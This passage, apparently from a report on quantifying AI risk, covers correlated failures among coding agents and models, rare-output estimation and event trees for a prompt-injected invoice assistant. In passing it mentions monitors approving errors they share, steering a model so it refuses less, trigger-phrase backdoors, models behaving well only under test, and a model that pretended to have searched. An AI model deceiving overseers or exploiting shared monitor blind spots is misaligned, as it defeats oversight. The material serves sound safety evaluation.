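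The formula is still useful for checking a claim. If a developer says that three safeguards, each failing 1% of the time, will all fail together only once in 100,000 cases, a regulator can calculate the implied β, which is below 0.1%. For the claim to hold, fewer than one failure in 1,000 could be shared, and the developer should be able to explain why so few are.

### The launch program, written by AI

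*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested AI coding agents on the specification Knight and Leveson had used forty years earlier. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

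Most of these joint failures probably come from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which is far too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

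The ratio of observed to expected joint failures depends heavily on which programs are included. It is 3.7 for all 48 programs, but 155 for the 13 written in Pascal, the language the students had used. A high ratio is good evidence of a link, but ratios from different experiments are hard to compare.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents. But the averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and any two good programs will outvote it. Voting can't help if two of the three programs share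 the geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed basic tests. They then compared the actual gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of that potential gain, while groups from different models achieved 44%. Groups of five did no better. Reliability rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. Using different languages helped a little, and changing the prompt's wording hardly helped.

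Failures were more closely linked on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did so on edge cases. Unusual conditions trigger rare failures, so a developer who tests two safeguards only on typical requests will probably underestimate how strongly their failures are linked.

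Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them contained the same underlying mistake. An analyst who saw only the patterns would have thought the programs quite diverse.

### The same wrong answer

Two language models that fail the same question may also give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

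Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because many questions have one especially plausible wrong option. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models look wrong in the same way. Some of the agreement therefore probably comes from the questions, much as Eckhardt and Lee would expect. An operator who only wants to know how often two models fail together can ignore the source of the agreement. It matters when choosing a remedy, because a question that misleads every current model may well mislead one from a new vendor.

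Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Comparing accurate models needs care because they often agree simply by both being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5 on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those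 from other developers in its group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key, all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A monitor may likewise approve an error because it would have made the same one.

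It is less clear that the link always grows as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, perhaps because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The three studies use different tasks and measures, and none includes the most capable models of 2026, so a developer would be unwise to assume either trend for its own system.

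### What mixing vendors buys

Using models from several vendors helps. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, it increased the achieved share of the potential gain from about a quarter to a little under half. The result depended heavily on which models were paired. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the potential gain in groups of three, while some pairs of weak models gained very little.

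But mixing models can make results worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote a better model that was right. In the programming experiment, no combination beat the best single model either. A buyer should measure the best model on its own before deciding whether a second or third is worth the extra contracts and testing.

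Instead of taking a vote among the models, a user could send a lawyer every question on which they disagree. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so they could all be wrong without anyone noticing on at most 1.6%, although the lawyer might have a great many questions to read. According to Knight and Leveson, Airbus used two programs in this way to control the flaps and slats of the A310. If the programs' outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects, and the crew can still fly and land the aircraft safely.

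Shared training data is probably the main limit on mixing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two models may have in common. A new vendor brings a different training procedure and perhaps a different base model, but both vendors have typically trained on much of the same public text and code. The results of Kim and colleagues fit this explanation. After they allowed for accuracy and other features, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more than other pairs in the set of 71 models, and about seven points more in the larger set. Changing vendors would therefore leave most of the agreement in place. Nobody has yet shown that training data is the cause, and Goel and colleagues treat the reason for the growing similarity as an open question.

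Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of that is legitimate, because any good model would rank unsuitable applicants low.

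Combining safeguards that work in different ways helps more than combining different brands of model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a rule-based gate and a model-based gate failed almost independently on a set of dangerous agent actions, whereas two model-based gates missed far more of the same actions than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller's argument suggests deliberately choosing a safeguard that is strong where the existing one is weak. The pair needs testing against attackers who know about both safeguards and against agents that coordinate, since either could cause joint failures that don't appear when inputs are tested one at a time.

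*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a test for cases where one model checks another's work. The tester divides the checker's miss rate on the other model's errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. Suppose the monitor in the invoice service misses 12% of the assistant's own errors but only 4% of errors that staff have planted. The ratio is 3, meaning the monitor is three times as likely to miss the errors it is there to catch. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the assistant's, or the ratio will reflect the difference in difficulty instead of a shared weakness.

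A ratio can also get worse while a system gets safer. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If two vendors correct their models against the same public list of attacks, the models may then fail mainly on attacks missing from the list. Each model fails less often, but a larger share of the remaining failures is common to both. A developer should therefore record how often both safeguards fail together as well as the ratio, and remeasure the two figures whenever either vendor updates its model.

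## Estimating rare behaviour from tests

A developer can count joint failures only if some occur during testing, and many of the failures that most need a plan are too rare to appear. The developer may send several thousand queries to a new model, see nothing wrong, and still not know what will happen once the model answers millions of queries a day. A test with no failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate, and a short calculation gives that limit.

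### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time it answers a query, and that the answers are independent of one another. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, testers take as their upper bound the value of p at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

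p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be just under one in 1,000, and at that rate a billion uses would produce almost a million failures.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
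|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. A developer who then fixes the fault has changed the system and, strictly speaking, has to restart the count of tests from zero.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. They commonly require that a flight-critical component fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion flights without a failure, which would take a single test rig about 3.4 million years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that no statistical method avoids this difficulty. They also find that reliability growth models, which predict future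 failures from how failures become less frequent as programmers fix faults, need far too much testing.

Others who work on safety-critical software broadly agree. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

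AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and collect three million answers quickly. But that is too many answers for people to check, so another model has to do it. If that model wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise 3,000 false alarms, and the few real failures, if any, will be mixed in with them. Even if the test found no failures at all, there could still be 1,000 in a billion uses.

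### Forecasting the worst query

A test can reveal more if the tester asks each query many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that produces a refusal 999 times may produce a harmful answer the next time. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single answer to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. Every query in a test can have an elicitation probability above zero even if the test shows no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

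They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.63 and a p of 50% gives 0.37, so riskier queries have higher scores.

The forecast depends on how quickly queries become scarce as the score rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such things as the highest flood in a century, shows that the largest values in a big sample usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, in which log S(ψ) is close to a straight line once the scores are high enough:

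log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, this rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting the score back gives the forecast, p = e^(−e^(−Q)). The paper's formula for Q has log n − b in the brackets, which is presumably a misprint for log n + b, because the minus sign does not follow from the line before it.

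In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Between the two, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the forecast's straight line holds, −log p falls by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows another tenfold.

| Queries | −log p of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
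|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1.7% |

A tester who asked the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen nothing. But the worst of 100,000 queries should succeed about once in 60 attempts (1.7%), and a patient user could easily make that many. The formula gives the same percentage with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the misprinted sign, it would give 99.6%.

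The same line gives the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful answer, which takes one run of the model per query.

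The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The average error of the forecasts fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Given the size of the average error, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 100 on average.

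Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A planner who treats the method's forecast as an upper bound will still be wrong about one time in three.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from the larger probabilities, since 100 answers are too few to measure probabilities much below 1%. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power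 or resist being switched off.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked whether it does. They also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would quickly make that assumption false.

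The forecast can be accurate for gradual weaknesses and still miss a flaw that has a specific trigger, which is a deeper problem for anyone planning for shared failures. The line extrapolates only the kind of weakness that produced the ten highest scores. Suppose a separate flaw makes the model fail whenever a query contains a certain date, and one query in ten million does. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include that date, and without it the ten highest scores will show no sign of the flaw.

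### Making the rare answer common

Measuring a small elicitation probability by counting is slow. If a query produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to that query. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version gives it 50% of the time. The unsafe version gives it 5,000 times as often, so the tester counts each occurrence as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, the harmful answer should appear about 250 times. The estimate is then 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. In practice there are many different harmful answers, and each is weighted by its probability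 under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the unsafe version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers with very large weights dominate the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any answer that the original can give but the unsafe version never does. The researchers therefore blend the two versions, or let the original take over after the first few words, and choose the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

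Researchers first showed why single answers mislead by putting 313 harmful queries to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when they answered once. After 10,000 answers per query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries and Qwen to 64%. Importance sampling then matched the results of this repeated sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

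Harmless-looking changes of wording greatly altered the results. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each query. For one query, the estimated probability of the behaviour in Llama rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The higher figure is easy to check, but 10,000 answers would be far too few to confirm the lower one. A safety claim about a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also treats the input as fixed, and acknowledges that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs.

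Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the worst result among unseen queries. However, they split the reworded queries at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up on both sides of the split, which makes the test easier than one with new questions. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor seldom has. The experiments left out reasoning models and longer conversations.

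### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). Their models always gave the same answer to the same input. They used very small models so that they could check their estimates against the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They calculated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs of the model, whereas each estimate could use 65,536.

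The researchers compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. The first is importance sampling again, this time applied to inputs. An algorithm searches for inputs that produce the token, and the tester corrects the estimate for the search's bias towards those inputs. The second works even if the token never appears in testing. The tester records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

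Importance sampling was more accurate, but it can fail completely if the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function for which nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would be hopeless, although the probability of each output is easy to work out. A search could fail in much the same way on a model that has a secret trigger phrase, or on one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

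Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that the search often finds nothing for the rarest tokens, which gives an estimated probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with these zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust all the estimates, but a developer would not have the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu also showed that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If underestimates are much worse, recombining internal records can be the better choice because it tends to overestimate. All this work concerns models with at most four layers and outputs of a single token, so it is some way from practical use.

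### Reaching the tail in stages

A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can estimate how often a rare event happens by working towards it in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often models produce excessively long answers, which waste computing power.

For one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. They made small changes to those prompts, kept only changes that stayed above 878, and again selected the top tenth, which exceeded 1,719 tokens. The next stage reached 8,118. In the last group, about a third of the prompts produced answers of 20,000 tokens or more. Multiplying the shares gives the probability for the original random prompts:

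0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%, or about one in 3,000.

This took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such answer on average, too few for a useful estimate. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens much more often, on 1.3% of the prompts.

These figures don't describe what happens to real users. The prompts are strings of 40 tokens chosen with the help of a small language model, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to make the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. The method agreed well with direct counting in the four cases they checked, but they have not validated it for much rarer events.

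The stages also require a behaviour that comes in degrees. Answer length works because slightly longer answers show that the search is getting closer to a very long one. When a model either leaks a password or doesn't, there may be no partial result to guide the search.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that users had with the previous one. OpenAI takes a random sample of real conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same check on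 real traffic to see whether the forecast was right.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance.

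The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not overall. Most of its advantage came from the kinds whose rates had changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. Such differences matter more for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that the developer must somehow reproduce.

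Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the test using public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a regulator to tell common problems from rare ones.

The simulation is least useful for the rarest events. The researchers estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 clean conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. As one remedy, they suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance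 sampling.

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the experiments | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Answer probabilities, or many answers per query | 100 to 1,000 queries | More queries from the same source |
| Unsafe version of the model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | 500 to 1,000 answers per query | One query in one wording |
| Search or recombination (Wu and Hilton) | Weights | 65,536 runs per estimate | Artificial text, one-token outputs |
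| Stages (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers only | 200 to 3,700 answers | Artificial prompts, behaviour that comes in degrees |
| Replayed conversations (Williams and colleagues) | Recent conversations | About 1.3 million conversations over four releases | Users who behave like recent ones |

A good first step for a developer with recent traffic is to replay it, because replay is the only method here whose forecasts were later compared with real rates. The worst-query forecast can extend the results to larger numbers of queries. A regulator without access to the weights can use public conversations for common problems and stages for behaviour that comes in degrees, but has little basis for estimating the rate of a sudden, rare failure.

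### One at a time or all at once

These methods all estimate a rate per query or per answer for a fixed mix of queries. They do not show whether the failures will be spread out or happen together. A forecast of ten failures a day on average could be correct if there are about ten every day, or if there are none for a year and then 3,650 in one afternoon because a news event leads many people to ask the same kind of question.

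The rule of three can be badly wrong if n counts trials that aren't independent. In the fleet of 1,000 copies that all fail together on one day in 10,000, the first 1,000 days will probably produce a million days of work by individual copies without a failure. Setting n to a million gives an upper bound of three in a million, which is more than 30 times too low. Because the copies all fail together, each day tests the shared flaw only once, so n should be 1,000 and the correct upper bound is 0.3%.

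The right n depends on what might trigger the flaw. If the trigger might be a faulty update, n is the number of updates, even if the fleet gives billions of successful answers between them. After 12 updates without a shared failure, the exact form of the rule gives an upper bound of 22%, so the record is still consistent with one update in five making the whole fleet fail.

Averaging over time also hides clusters. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments during that time may explain part of this. A forecast based on several months of traffic would smooth out these swings, and a single bad day would barely affect it.

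A developer can look for clusters by recording when each failure occurs and counting failures per day. If failures are independent and average ten a day, about 19 days in 20 should have between 4 and 16. Many days with none and a few with 50 would suggest a common cause, even if the average matched the forecast. This check cannot reveal a trigger that has never occurred, so planners have to rely on expert judgement and diagrams of how an accident could unfold.

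## Estimating accidents that have never happened

Analysts can't use past frequency to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. But most accidents require several things to go wrong in turn, and people can often measure or judge how likely each of those is. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also adopted it.

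### An event tree for a stolen payment

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. In the invoice service, the starting event could be a thief sending an invoice with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant draft a payment to the thief. The monitor may catch the payment. If it doesn't, the clerk may reject it. If the clerk approves it, the bank may still recover the money.

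| Step | Best estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting event: assistant drafts a payment to a thief | 1 a year | 0.2 a year | 5 a year |
| Detection fails: monitor passes it | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| Containment fails: clerk approves it | 10% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Harm follows: bank can't recover the money | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Result: money lost | 1 in 625 years | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 4 years |

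The best estimates multiply to 1 × 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0016 losses a year, or one every 625 years. The low and high results are both improbable, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Analysts get a more realistic range from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each step's range and multiplies the values together, thousands of times.

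Suppose the errors in the estimates are unrelated and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Then 90% of the results fall between about one loss in 8,700 years and one in 45 years. The average, which a company needs when it sets money aside for losses, is about one in 175 years. That is more than three times the best estimate, because a few high results raise the average more than many low ones reduce it.

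Errors are often related, however. An analyst who is too optimistic about the monitor is probably too optimistic about the clerk as well, and the true range is then wider. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, deals with this by taking all the values in each round of the simulation from the same expert.

### A branch for the shared cause

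Each percentage in an event tree should describe only the cases that reach that step, so the clerk's 10% should apply only to payments that the monitor has already passed. If the company got that figure by planting errors for the clerk to find, it is the clerk's overall error rate. Using it in the tree assumes that errors the monitor misses are no harder for the clerk to catch than other errors.

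A false entry in the list of open orders would break that assumption. The monitor would match the invoice to the false order, and the clerk would read a summary that mentions the same order. The false order therefore needs its own branch. Suppose the thief has planted one in 2% of attacks, and that both checks then always fail.

| Path to a loss | Calculation | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| False order planted, so both checks fail | 1 × 2% × 40% | 0.0080 |
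| No false order, and each check fails separately | 1 × 98% × 2.04% × 8.16% × 40% | 0.00065 |
| Total | | 0.00865, or 1 in 116 years |

The separate failure rates are lower than before, to keep the monitor's overall miss rate at 4% and the clerk's at 10%. Neither check has become worse, but a loss is now more than five times as likely. If the company tolerates one loss in 500 years, adding the extra branch changes the service's result from a pass to a fail.

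Leaving out the branch also leads analysts to the wrong remedy. Halving the chance of a false order removes almost half the risk, while halving the clerk's separate errors removes only about 4%. Without the branch, analysts would expect halving the clerk's error rate to halve the risk. When they know roughly how many failures are shared but not why, they can use the beta factor to add a similar branch.

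### Drawing each cause once

A tree becomes unwieldy when one cause affects many steps, because the analyst has to draw all the later branches twice. In a Bayesian network, each event appears once, with arrows from the events that influence it and a table of its probabilities given whether those events occur. Arrows would run from the false order to both the monitor and the clerk.

The network also shows how one observation should change the other estimates. Suppose the company learns that the monitor has passed a payment to a thief. The monitor does this in 4% of attacks, and a false order accounts for half of those cases, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a false order rises from 2% to

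0.02 × 1 ÷ 0.04 = 50%.

The chance that the clerk approves the payment is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 8.16%, or about 54%, instead of 10%.

Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks that contain small trees. They recommend drawing a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a common parent of the steps it affects. A network can also include a "leak", a probability for causes missing from the diagram. They set theirs to zero to keep their first models simple, and they did not model the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more attackers. They acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total risk when a few rare losses are far larger than the rest.

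### Near misses as precursors

Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme for this purpose since 1979. When equipment fails at a nuclear plant, analysts use a risk model of that plant to calculate the probability that the failure would have led to reactor core damage. They class the event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

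The invoice company could do the same. Suppose the monitor passes a payment to a thief, but the clerk happens to know the real supplier and rejects it. The estimated chance that this event would have ended in a loss is 4% (10% × 40%) without the false-order branch and about 22% (54% × 40%) with it. A model that omits a shared cause can therefore make a near miss look much less serious than it was.

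The company can also use precursors to test its model. By the best estimates, the monitor should miss an average of one attack every 25 years. If those estimates are right, the probability that it misses two in the first year is below one in 1,000. If it does miss two, the company has probably underestimated either the number of attacks or the monitor's error rate.

Nuclear regulators can apply this method to decades of reports about similar plants. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust statistics and point out that an incident with one model may reveal little about the next model.

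### Asking experts

When there are no data, analysts ask experts for estimates, and a structured procedure reduces some of the usual errors. The SaferAI studies use one called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The experts then compare their reasons and answer again. They don't have to agree, because the analyst combines the final answers mathematically. The discussion is mainly meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence.

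In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware, one step in a cyber attack, with an AI system's help. Forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts saw five hacking exercises from a test called Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the AI could solve.

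Seven experts answered every question, but two had misunderstood the task, which left five usable sets of answers. For the easiest exercise, the final estimates ranged from 25.5% to 28%. For the hardest, three experts said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the other two both said 38%.

The three people who gave high estimates had discussed the exercises in one group, and the two who gave low estimates had discussed them in another. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a great deal from such an AI. The second thought that real malware involves many connected problems, which isolated exercises don't capture. More exercises of the same kind would not settle that disagreement. People who talk only to one another can also come to share an error, so the five answers are less informative than they seem and may amount to only two independent opinions.

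### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. These figures all depend on the AI's test score, so a more capable AI can change all of them at once.

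Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, a model of a ransomware attack on small companies, because the work needed so many estimates. The researchers approached 43 people and nine accepted. Each had to make about 50 estimates and give a range and reasons for every one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight models by playing five different security experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

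The researchers compared the human and simulated estimates on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together magnified these differences, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model and could easily make the same errors.

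The human experts also disagreed widely with one another, especially on quantities. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. But the correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and the width of their range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08, so some experts were probably much too confident.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts gave operational friction as a reason, but part of the fall seems to be an artefact of the ranges they gave. These tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for attacks without AI, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average. Murray and colleagues advise against using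 the exact numbers for decisions.

All nine models concern people who misuse AI, and they assume that attackers have full access to its dangerous abilities. A developer would have to add branches for its own safeguards and for anything those safeguards share. The experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, so their estimates account for a shared cause only if they thought of it.

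Expert review can catch some mistakes. Murray and colleagues describe a check in which the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. He could therefore spot planted errors, but the other nine figures could still have been wrong.

### Bands instead of points

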